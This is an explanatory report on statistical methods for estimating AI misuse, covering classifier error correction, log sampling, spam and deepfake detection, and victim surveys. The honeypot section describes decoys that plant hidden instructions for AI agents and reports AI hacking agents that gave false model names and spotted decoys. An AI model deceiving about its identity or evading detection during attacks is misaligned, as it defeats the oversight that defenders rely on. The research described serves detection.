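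Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the police logs, a labeller that caught every real case and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the others would give a measured rate of about 12.8% if the true rate were 5%.

Rare misuse is much harder to measure this way. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 includes a request for help with fraud, and that the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In 10,000 conversations, it will flag on average 0.9 real cases and about 10 innocent ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be real. A provider that published the flagged rate would report about 11 times the true rate of misuse.

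The formula recovers the right answer from these figures, since (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) is 0.0001. But it does so only if the provider knows the specificity almost exactly. The same flagged rate gives very different answers when the assumed specificity changes slightly:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 6.6 |
| 99.92% | 3.2 |
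| 99.90% | 1.0 |
| 99.88% | −1.2 |

A negative rate is impossible, so the provider would report zero. Measuring the specificity precisely enough to choose between these rows takes a lot of work. If reviewers tested the labeller on 10,000 innocent conversations and it wrongly flagged 10, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 99.82% to 99.95%, which covers the whole table.

The correction also assumes that the error rates measured in the test apply to all traffic. They may not, because errors cluster in particular kinds of conversation. Anthropic found that its safety classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, programming questions about networks, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Flags could therefore rise in a month when many people were looking for work, and a formula using last month's specificity would then overestimate misuse.

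*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label conversations on web forums, found a bias that remained after correcting for measured error rates, because the errors depended on a comment's position in the conversation. The bias did not appear in dialogues with chatbots, but a provider should still measure its labeller's errors on each important kind of conversation, not just on average. Pinterest treats the correction as optional and normally publishes the uncorrected figure while tracking the labeller's error rates over time. This is reasonable for following a trend but less so for stating how common something is.

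### Reviewing flagged and unflagged conversations separately

Reviewers can avoid much of this difficulty by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, because the labeller's specificity then no longer matters. They also need to read a sample of the unflagged conversations to find out what the labeller missed. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, because it divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate.

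Suppose that a provider has 100 million conversations and its classifier flags 100,000 of them.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 99.9 million |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Real cases found | 50 | 0 |
| Estimated real cases | 5,000 | 0 |
| Plausible range | 3,700 to 6,500 | 0 to 30,000 |

Reviewers found that 5% of the flagged conversations were real cases, so the flagged group contains about 5,000 real cases. They found none in their sample of the unflagged group, but that group may still contain some. If 1 unflagged conversation in 10,000 were a real case, a sample of 10,000 would contain none 37% of the time.

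The upper limit is the highest misuse rate at which a sample with no misuse would still be plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misuse in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally call a result implausible when its chance is below 5%, and this chance falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*. This shortcut, the rule of three, works well once *n* is above about 30. For a sample of 10,000 conversations, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 30,000 in 99.9 million.

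The provider should therefore report between roughly 4,000 and 36,000 cases, or 4 to 36 per 100,000 conversations. The classifier could be catching anywhere from about one in seven of them to nearly all. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the group in which reviewers found nothing. Finding one case among the 10,000 conversations reviewed in that group would have tripled the central estimate, from 5,000 to 15,000, because each represents 9,990 conversations.

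Software that calculates a margin of error automatically can miss this. The usual formula bases the uncertainty on how much the reviewed cases differ, so with 10,000 innocent conversations it would put the unflagged group at exactly zero, with no margin of error. The reported total would then be about 5,000, plus or minus 1,400. Anyone making such an estimate should check whether any large group produced no cases and, if so, add the limit from the rule of three.

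The range narrows in proportion to the number of unflagged conversations reviewers read. If they found nothing in 100,000 conversations, the upper limit would fall to 3,000. But if reviewers recognise only half of the real cases they read, the limit doubles.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) uses the rule on real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed a random 600 of 20,000 conversations without seeing how the automatic judge had labelled them. They looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and checked whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. For cases the system missed altogether, the study reports only an upper limit of 3 ÷ *n*. With 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%, or about 100 of the 20,000.

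According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A Claude model later screened every message that a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing, known as red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

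Reading all 62 transcripts shows whether any of them were misuse, apart from errors of judgement. But finding no misuse in 30 of the 378 transcripts is consistent with a rate of up to about 10%, so nearly 40 of the 378 could have been misuse. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Staff could have resolved it by reading the other 348.

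The Next Web mentions no check of the unflagged messages. If staff had read 10,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, the upper limit on misuse would still have been about 40,000 of the 133 million. A random sample small enough for people to read can't give much reassurance about misuse this rare and dangerous. Experts could instead write realistic requests for help with a weapon, mix them into the logs and count how many the screening model flags. That would measure the model's sensitivity, but only to the kinds of requests the experts had thought of.

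Reviewers can also bias a range by choosing when to stop. If they recalculate the range every day and stop once they like it, it will be wrong more often than its stated 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method that stays valid whenever they stop and uses labels from language models to reduce the number that people must supply. To estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines to within a range ten percentage points wide, it needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best rival method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation. A range of ten points is a thousand times as wide as a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000, so measuring rare misuse would still take many human labels even with savings of this size.

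### What providers have published

Providers already sample their logs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, such as those about debugging code, and a model writes a title for each cluster. For research, the system discards clusters that have too few users or still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94% to the correct category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a random sample of a million, which the team used to describe Claude's main uses, would cost about $490.

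Clio can also show where a safety classifier fails. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score a random sample of conversations for signs of harm and compared the scores with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages give a rough idea of how much a count of flagged conversations leaves out, but the comparison assumes that one Claude model's scores are correct.

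Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) strongly advises against using cluster descriptions from the tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to measure how often harm occurs. Claude's instructions favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. It will also find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one. For measuring prevalence, Anthropic recommends fixed categories that include an option such as "nothing notable".

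The tool can also miss rare misuse. If 1 in 10,000 conversations included a request for help with fraud, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations, which might be too few or too varied to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that the tool is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

The published figures closest to a misuse rate don't give misuse as a share of all conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. This could mean 3 conversations in 100 against 1 in 100, or 3 in a million against 1 in a million. The ratio is also hard to measure, because a customer checking a suspicious message and a fraudster trying to improve the same message enter nearly identical text.

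Providers have published more about other harms than about misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates how often users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can move the figures significantly, as we would expect from the table of assumed specificities. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports a rising rate of conversations in which Claude may weaken users' control over their own decisions. Both companies could apply the same methods to fraud or hacking. A low rate would reassure the public, but a provider may fear that any rate above zero will make headlines. The UK AI Security Institute looks for misuse in openly available usage data but gives no rate in its account of that work.

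### Misuse that a sample of logs misses

Like a count of bans, a sample of one provider's logs leaves out offenders who use open-weight models, some of which are now small enough to run on a phone.

Offenders can also split a job so that no single conversation looks wrong. Using Clio, Anthropic found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the company's rules, but the coordination between accounts did, and the company removed them. Reviewers who read a random sample of those conversations one at a time would have passed every one. A provider can reduce this problem by sampling accounts, reading a month of each account's activity and looking for others that behave the same way. But it cannot see the whole job when a fraudster writes a letter with one company's model, translates it with another's and makes the fake letterhead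 with a third.

Some requests look the same whatever their purpose. A plumber or a fraudster might ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, and an administrator or an intruder might ask how to scan a network. Reviewers who must label every conversation "misuse" or "innocent" will guess at these, and the total will not show which labels were guesses. A third category for unclear cases would let the provider report the uncertainty. If reviewers of the 1,000 flagged conversations found 50 clear cases of misuse and 150 that could be either, the flagged group would contain between 5,000 and 20,000 cases of misuse, before allowing for sampling error.

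Only the provider can draw the sample. The self-harm framework found no public source with complete counts for its question. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools public conversations instead.

Public collections of AI conversations are large, but they are not random samples. *ShareChat* (2025) explains that WildChat, a set of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, came from people who received free access in return for letting researchers share their logs. Fraudsters have good reason to decline those terms. Other users may come to such services to see what a model will refuse, and Tamkin and colleagues found more attempts to test models' limits in another public set of a million conversations.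 Misuse could therefore be rarer or more common in these collections than in ordinary use.

A provider can check how far public logs mislead by comparing them with its own traffic. OpenAI had five of its recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. It then compared the rate of model misbehavior in those replies with the rate in its own traffic, estimated from at least 200,000 conversations per model. If a provider compared rates of user misuse in the same way, outside researchers could use the results to adjust what they find in WildChat.

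Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outside researchers choose what to study. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Anthropic drew the samples, Claude labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. The company altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, including those that described how users got around its safeguards.

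None of the three studies was designed to measure misuse, and their samples would not have suited that purpose. The samples excluded business customers and everyone using Claude through its API, which lets other software use the model. A gang sending thousands of letters automatically would probably use the API. The researchers also could not check the labels, because they never saw the conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

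An outside auditor could solve part of this problem while the logs stay with the provider. The auditor would choose the random numbers that select the conversations, so the provider could no longer choose which ones the estimate came from. The sample would include API traffic, and a few cleared reviewers would label a subset of it on the provider's own computers.

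## Detecting AI in spam, attacks and online media

Outsiders can't sample a provider's logs, but they can collect what offenders send and post. A phishing email reaches the victim's mail server whichever model wrote it, so this evidence covers open-weight models as well as the large services. Nobody can be certain whether a chatbot wrote a particular email, but an analyst can estimate the share that chatbots wrote by measuring how often a detector is wrong and correcting its results for those errors.

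### Using old emails to measure false positives

Fluent AI text was rare before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people wrote nearly all the phishing emails of 2021. If an analyst runs a detector on those emails, almost everything it flags is a false positive. This lets the analyst estimate the detector's false-positive rate on real offenders' emails without anyone labeling them by hand.

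Suppose a detector flags 4% of phishing emails from 2021 and 30% of this year's, and it catches 90% of emails known to come from AI. The usual correction for wrong labels then becomes:

*AI share = (flagged now − flagged before) ÷ (sensitivity − flagged before)*

This gives (0.30 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04), or about 30%. The answer matches the flagged rate only because the missed AI emails and the false positives happen to cancel out. Other error rates would give different answers:

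| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 30% |
| 8% | 90% | 27% |
| 4% | 60% | 46% |
| 4% | 100% | 27% |

Analysts can't measure sensitivity with old emails. They need emails known to come from AI, which they usually have to generate themselves, and offenders may use other models and prompts. But sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the last row gives a lower limit of 27% for the share of emails that came from AI, if the false-positive rate is still 4%.

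That rate may have changed, because people pick up phrases from chatbots and scammers move on to new subjects. The analyst can check this by measuring the rate separately on emails from 2021 and from early 2022. If it changed over that period, when hardly anyone had a chatbot, it has probably changed since.

As with rare misuse in a provider's logs, the result is unreliable if the flagged rate is close to the false-positive rate.

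### Spam and business email fraud

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago used this method with Barracuda, an email security company. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the data as hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, all of which the company had detected. The researchers ran three detectors and measured each one's errors on emails from before ChatGPT and on emails they generated with AI. They took their main figures from the detector whose flags were most often right.

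By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages, fraudulent emails that typically ask a senior employee for a payment. The researchers call these estimates conservative, which is reasonable because a detector that rarely flags human writing as AI tends to miss more AI writing.

The AI emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency than the others. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording got past filters. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes the lead author, Wei Hao, as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails and have not changed their strategies. The study is good evidence that spammers use AI, but it doesn't show how much extra harm results.

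Barracuda's 14% figure also helps to interpret complaints to the FBI. Only 0.5% of the complaints about business email compromise in 2025 mentioned AI. If AI wrote 14% of those emails and every mention was right, about one in 25 victims of AI-written emails noticed the AI and reported it. The comparison is rough, because the FBI hears mostly about attacks that got through and Barracuda's data contain attacks it caught.

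AI's measured share of spam depends on how analysts count, because AI can reword each message. Suppose one spammer sends 1,000 identical emails and another uses AI to send 1,000 reworded versions of one email. AI accounts for half the emails, and half the spammers use it. If an analyst removes duplicates first, as is common, the first spammer's emails count as one and AI's share of emails rises to 99.9%.

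The blog post's title refers to the inbox, but its text refers to the junk folder, and AI's share of emails can differ greatly between them. Suppose AI wrote 500 of 1,000 phishing emails, and a filter stops 480 of those and 400 of the rest. AI's share is then 55% in the junk folder and 17% in the inbox. If the filter were worse at recognising AI emails than human ones, AI's share would be larger in the inbox. The claim also became broader as others repeated it. The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry that software wrote for the incident monitor, states that AI generates over half of "all spam and malicious emails", although the figure for business email compromise was 14%.

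### Why security companies' figures differ

Some security companies publish much higher figures for phishing. KnowBe4 (2026), which sells email security and staff training, said in April that "86% of phishing attacks were AI driven" over the previous six months. The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) gives the company's earlier figures as 80% for 2024 and 84% for 2025.

Baker and Cartier (2026), in *Phishing Trends Report*, found signs of AI in fewer than 5% of attacks each month for most of the same period, until November 2025, then in 56% in December and 40% in January. They analysed phishing emails that got past filters and that employees then reported to Hoxhunt, a competing training company where both authors work.

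| Emails | Evidence of AI | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in the Columbia study | Detector tested on old emails | April 2025 | 51% |
| Business email compromise in the Columbia study | Detector tested on old emails | April 2025 | 14% |
| Phishing reported to Hoxhunt | Visible signs in the email or web page | Monthly to November 2025 | Under 5% |
| Phishing reported to Hoxhunt | Visible signs in the email or web page | December 2025 | 56% |
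| Phishing in KnowBe4's data | "AI driven" | Six months to spring 2026 | 86% |

Definitions probably explain much of the gap. The Register describes the 86% as campaigns with "some sort of use of AI" and mentions automated research on targets as well as writing. An email written entirely by a person could count if the sender used AI to find the recipient's job title. But a filter scans only the finished email, so a company would have to infer most such uses. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) says its statistics come from the company's own products unless otherwise stated, but the press release doesn't explain what made an attack "AI driven".

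Most phishing emails are so short that detecting AI from the text alone would be difficult. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Phishing Emails Almost Impossible to Detect, Report Finds* (2023), the security company Egress found that 44.9% of phishing emails had fewer than 250 characters, the minimum that many detectors need. Another 26.5% had fewer than 500, so Egress concluded that detectors would fail or be unreliable on 71.4% of attacks. Jack Chapman, then Egress's head of threat intelligence, now holds a similar post at KnowBe4 and presents the 86% figure. If emails are still that short, that figure must depend mostly on clues other than the text, or on text too short to judge reliably.

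Baker and Cartier list their clues of AI use, which include emojis beside key actions, rounded buttons, highlighted boxes with a thick left border, and labels such as "Main Content" in the email's hidden code. Language models often produce code like this, but so do web designers, and the report gives no false-positive rate. Hoxhunt could estimate one by looking for the same clues in phishing emails from 2021.

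The 14-fold surge that Hoxhunt reports is a rise in AI's share of phishing emails, from 4% to 56% in a month, not in their number. If the number of other phishing emails stayed the same, AI emails rose about 30-fold. If the total stayed the same, other phishing fell by more than half. The November sample was smaller than the later ones, although its 4% was in line with earlier months. A few large campaigns could have caused much of the change, particularly at Christmas, when fake offers such as free phones were the most common theme. The fall to 40% in January fits that explanation, but it could also be explained by an increase in ordinary phishing.

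The definition behind KnowBe4's earlier figure narrowed as others repeated it. Security Magazine's *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI* reported that 82.6% of the emails KnowBe4 analysed "exhibited some use of AI". An academic survey, *SoK* (2025), then attributed the 82% to large language models.

The Columbia study's figures are the most reliable of these because the researchers measured their detectors' errors on real emails. But the figures date from April 2025, when AI's share of both kinds of email was still rising, so the current shares are probably higher.

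### Estimating a share without judging individual emails

Detectors judge emails one at a time. An analyst who needs only the overall share can estimate it directly from word frequencies. Suppose that the word "ensure" appears in 2% of human emails, 12% of AI emails and 5% of this year's phishing emails. The frequencies are related as follows:

*observed frequency = (1 − AI share) × human frequency + AI share × AI frequency*

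Solving for the AI share gives (5 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2), or 30%. This is a simple mixture model, which treats the emails as a blend of two kinds of text in unknown proportions.

One word is a weak basis for an estimate, so real mixture models use many. For each text *x*, the analyst calculates P(x), the probability of its words in human writing, and Q(x), their probability in AI writing. A computer then finds the share *s* that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

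*sum over all texts of ln[(1 − s) × P(x) + s × Q(x)]*

A 200-character email gives little evidence of whether AI wrote it, but it adds a little information to the sum, so the method can use emails that are too short for a detector. The method needs a sample of AI writing to calculate Q, and the estimate will be wrong if that sample comes from one company's chatbot and offenders use a different model.

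The excess-vocabulary method estimates AI use without samples of AI-written text. The analyst uses documents from before ChatGPT to predict how common a word would be today without AI and compares the prediction with the word's actual frequency, much as epidemiologists calculate excess deaths in a pandemic. If the analyst predicts that 10% of documents would contain a word and 35% do, AI helped to write at least 25% of all the documents, assuming that nothing else made the word more popular. The true share may be much higher, because AI can help to write a document without adding that word.

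Researchers first used these methods on scientific papers and peer reviews, which have large, dated archives. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) also looked for words that suddenly became common in earlier years, when AI could not be the cause. One was "mitogenome" in 2016, which appeared mostly in a single journal. Spam is more prone to such false signals, because one gang's template can put the same word in millions of emails. Analysts should therefore track words that reflect style, such as "ensure", rather than subject, such as "parcel".

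*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) applied a new version of the method to the full text of open-access papers. By the end of 2025, 89% contained more AI-associated vocabulary than expected, a higher share than earlier studies had found. Using a chatbot to improve a paper's English isn't misuse, and the study doesn't suggest that AI wrote most of these papers. But if most scientists now use AI to help them write, it's unsurprising that many spammers do too. An analyst would need to apply the same method to ordinary emails to find out whether spammers rely on AI more than other people do.

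### Decoy computers that look for AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records the people and programs that attack it. It has no real users, so almost every attempt to log in is malicious. It is harder to tell whether the attacker is a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes decoy systems containing hidden instructions for language models. A script ignores these instructions, but an AI agent may follow them and reveal itself. The system also analysed response times, because a model can usually produce a new command faster than a person can type one. In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents.

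The decoys detected eight AI agents, or about one per million attempts. AI's share of attackers was probably higher, because a single script can make thousands of attempts. The count is also small enough that a true average of anywhere from about 4 to 16 agents could plausibly have produced it. It excludes agents that ignored the hidden instructions and criminals who used a chatbot to write an ordinary script. The decoys ran long before the surge in AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, so they can't show how common AI agents are now.

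Later work has made AI agents easier to identify. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions had become unreliable against the strongest models and could reveal the trap to an agent. The paper's decoys instead offer something valuable, such as database login details, and require the agent to state which model it uses and write a short justification. The researchers then compare the writing with samples from known models. In laboratory tests with 15 models, the system identified the right one in about 90% of runs.

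The agents often gave false names, which would distort any count based on those names. Agents gave a name in about 95% of runs, but in 32% they gave at least one false one, usually that of a retired model or a placeholder. Only 49% of all the names given were correct. One agent running Grok 4.6 connected 123 times under 69 different names, starting and ending with the name of an old OpenAI model. The researchers identified agents more accurately by ignoring names that agents commonly borrow and taking the first plausible one that remained, which was correct in 89% of runs.

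The 90% figure applies to tests in which every attacker was an AI agent running one of 15 known models. On the open internet, most attackers may be scripts, so the researchers would also need to know how often the system wrongly labels a script or a person as an agent. Honeypot logs from before 2022 could help measure this, as old emails do for spam, but only for clues such as timing, because the old decoys did not prompt attackers for written justifications.

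Some agents also avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI hacking agent correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% when they didn't. Counts from decoys will therefore tend to miss the most careful attackers. They will also miss attackers who target one company without scanning the internet for vulnerable computers.

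### Deepfakes in an election

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) covers 187,778 posts with images, collected from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around Canada's federal election. The researchers trained a detector on more than five million real and synthetic images, and it flagged 5.86% of the posts. They use "deepfake" for any image that the detector flagged as AI-generated, including jokes and cartoons.

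They tested the detector on 1,220 images from the same social media data, which they had checked by hand. It was right about 99.2% of the 1,057 real images and 77.9% of the 163 fakes. Correcting for these errors raises the estimate to 6.6%. Livernoche and colleagues note that their detector misses some fakes and that the true rate is therefore higher than the one they report. That is probably true overall, but the correction works differently on each platform:

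| Platform | Posts | Flagged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 2.2% | 1.8% |

With these error rates, the detector overcounts wherever it flags less than about 3.5% of posts, because false positives then outnumber missed fakes. The Bluesky figure is particularly uncertain because the detector's false-positive rate is based on only eight or nine mistakes in the test. That rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.5%, which would put the rate of fakes on Bluesky between 0.9% and 2.3%.

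Deepfakes appeared in 7.9% of the posts on X but received 0.52% of the views. Those the study classed as politically harmful received 0.12%. About half of the deepfakes were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits or overlays, which most people wouldn't call deepfakes. Realistic images that looked like news were rarer but got more views than most of the other political categories. The share of views is a better guide to how many people the images could have influenced than the share of posts, which better reflects how many people made or shared them.

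Comparisons between groups can mislead too. The detector flagged 9.2% of posts from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of posts from left-leaning ones. The figures were 9.7% and 6.4% on X alone, and 1.7% and 2.0% on Bluesky. Part of the overall gap exists because most right-leaning posts were on X, where deepfakes were more common among all groups.

The study also excluded reposts on X and accounts there with fewer than 100 followers, to limit spam, so its data would largely miss an organised disinformation campaign that used new accounts. Some earlier studies of AI images on social media relied on the notes that X's users attach to misleading posts. Like complaints to the police, those notes cover only what somebody recognised and reported. Other researchers asked a general-purpose AI model to classify the images, as Chen and colleagues did for the 2024 US election. Livernoche and colleagues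 argue that their purpose-built detector is more accurate.

### Ageing detectors and hidden uses

A detector that works well this year may miss the output of next year's models. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) built its detection experiment from 5,000 human emails and versions of them rewritten by one open-weight model, Vicuna 13B. It identifies detecting text from new or unknown models as a fundamental challenge.

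Suppose that AI writes half of all phishing emails in two successive years and that a detector wrongly flags 4% of human-written ones. In the first year, the detector catches 90% of the AI emails and flags 47% of all emails. By the second year, offenders have moved to newer models, and the detector catches 45% of the AI emails and flags 24.5% of all emails. An analyst who corrected for detector errors but still assumed a sensitivity of 90% would report that AI's share had fallen from 50% to 24%. Analysts can avoid this mistake by generating new test emails every few months with the latest models, including open-weight ones, and measuring the sensitivity again.

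Offenders can also remove the signs of AI. Anyone can delete the label "Main Content" from an email's code, or ask a chatbot to add a few spelling mistakes. If a popular phishing kit did this automatically, the share of emails with visible signs of AI could fall sharply even if criminals used AI as much as before.

Email filters don't cover phone calls, text messages or conversations on dating apps, so a rate for email can't be assumed to hold for fraud as a whole. They also can't detect AI use outside the email itself. A fraudster might ask a chatbot which companies have just appointed a new finance director and have it translate victims' replies, but write every email himself. The only records of what the AI did would be on his own computer or in the provider's logs.

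## Asking victims and offenders

Many uses of AI in crime leave nothing for a detector to examine, but the people involved may remember them. Criminologists have used victim surveys since the 1970s to find offences, such as burglaries, that were never reported to the police.

Unreported offences can be most of the total. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), from the research office of the UN children's agency, draws on surveys of about 21,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries. Children had reported fewer than 1% of cases of online sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and had told nobody about more than 40% of them. But a survey works only if victims know what happened to them and are willing to say so, and if few people who weren't victims say they were.

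### False alarms when victims are rare

Like a classifier that looks for rare misuse, a survey can produce more false positives than real cases. Suppose researchers survey 10,000 people, 20 of whom (0.2%) have been victims of a voice-cloning scam, and all 20 say so. If 1% of the other 9,980 people wrongly say yes, the researchers would count about 120 victims, a rate of 1.2%, which is six times the true one.

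People wrongly say yes when they misread a question, click the wrong box, answer as a joke or misremember something from three years ago as happening in the past year. Some victims also wrongly say no, but the sample has only 20 victims, compared with 9,980 people who could wrongly say yes. A larger sample doesn't help. With 100,000 people, the researchers would count 1,200 victims when there were 200, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number.

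David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, made this argument in *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use* (1997). He was criticising a telephone survey of nearly 5,000 American adults, about 1.3% of whom said they had used a gun in self-defence in the past year. This implied about 2.5 million uses a year, but if 1% of respondents had wrongly said yes, the true total would have been below 600,000. Hemenway noted that a 1994 opinion poll, read the same way, would show that more than a million Americans had met aliens.

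The US government's victim survey put the figure at around 100,000. Its interviewers asked about self-defence only after a respondent had described a crime, so a single careless yes could not create a case. Such screening removes many false positives, but it also misses people who would not call what happened to them a crime.

Online panels, whose members receive small rewards for answering questionnaires, are particularly prone to false positives. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reported that 12% of respondents under 30 in one such poll said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Researchers studying AI-enabled fraud could similarly ask about a scam they had invented. The share of people who claimed to have suffered it would be a rough measure of the false-positive rate.

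A few exaggerated answers can also inflate estimates of money lost, as Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley described in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the average loss rises by $50 a person, which adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million adults. Exaggerated answers don't cancel out against understated ones because nobody can report a loss below zero. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, two respondents' answers would have added $37 billion to the estimate if the agency had kept them.

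Florêncio and Herley concluded that most survey estimates of cybercrime losses depended largely on a handful of people's answers. Leaving out the largest answers doesn't fully solve this, because some of them are true and a few victims bear much of the loss. Researchers can at least contact those respondents to check what they reported, and publish the total with and without their answers.

### Whether people can know that AI was involved

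Some surveys about AI-enabled crime measure what people expect to happen, not what has happened to them. In July and August 2024, the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, asked 6,292 adults extra questions about AI in its yearly online survey of cybercrime. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan, 2026) reports that 18.7% agreed they were likely to become a victim of AI-enabled crime within 12 months. The extra questions covered worries and beliefs, and none asked whether the respondent had already been a victim.

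Voce and colleagues think people probably overestimate the risk. Respondents most often expected AI location tracking to affect them or someone they knew (45.5%). In the main survey, 2.9% said someone had stalked or harassed them online in the past year, with or without AI. The first question covers acquaintances and the future, but the gap is still far too wide to treat the expectations as a forecast. People who used more than three AI apps were also less worried than others. The researchers weighted the answers to match the Australian population, but were cautious about generalising to all Australians and did not convert the percentages into numbers of people.

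Questions about experience are more useful, but the victim may not know what tool the offender used. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries through the polling company YouGov in May and June 2023. The researchers first asked about sexual images made or shared without consent since the respondent turned 18. If a respondent reported a digitally altered image, the researchers asked whether it was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. Respondents could answer "don't know".

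Overall, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake sexual video of them. The researchers weighted this average by each country's population but did not use it to estimate the number of victims. The figure leaves out fake photographs, the main output of the "nudifying" apps that pupils use on classmates. The chain of questions should have screened out many careless answers, but not those of a person who clicked yes to everything. Victims can usually tell that a video is fake because they know they were never in it. It is harder for them to tell whether its maker used AI or ordinary editing software, and only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography.

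A newer survey shows how much this depends on the offence. For *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 through an online panel in March and April 2026. They asked respondents whether anyone had ever shared sexual images of them without consent, and whether an adult had ever asked them online to talk about sex or send sexual images. They then asked those who said yes, "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?"

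| | Share of all respondents | Share of these who said AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shared sexual images | 6.4% | 26.0% |
| An adult made sexual requests | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Either | 14.9% | 14.9% |

A girl who sees a nude picture of herself knows whether she posed for it, but a boy who has been chatting with what seemed to be a girl his own age can't tell whether an image generator made her face or a chatbot wrote her messages. The higher share for images may therefore reflect what victims can detect as much as what offenders do, as with the complaints to the FBI.

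Cubitt and colleagues counted "don't know" and "prefer not to say" as no AI, and they are confident that this kept them from overstating AI's role. The rule keeps unsure victims from inflating the estimate, but not people who wrongly say yes. The 14.9% of victims who reported AI are about 2.2% of all respondents, or roughly 43 people. If 1% of the sample had clicked yes throughout, they would account for 19 of the 43. The researchers removed 16 people who failed checks for speed, attention and duplicate answers, which makes such false reports less likely but doesn't rule them out.

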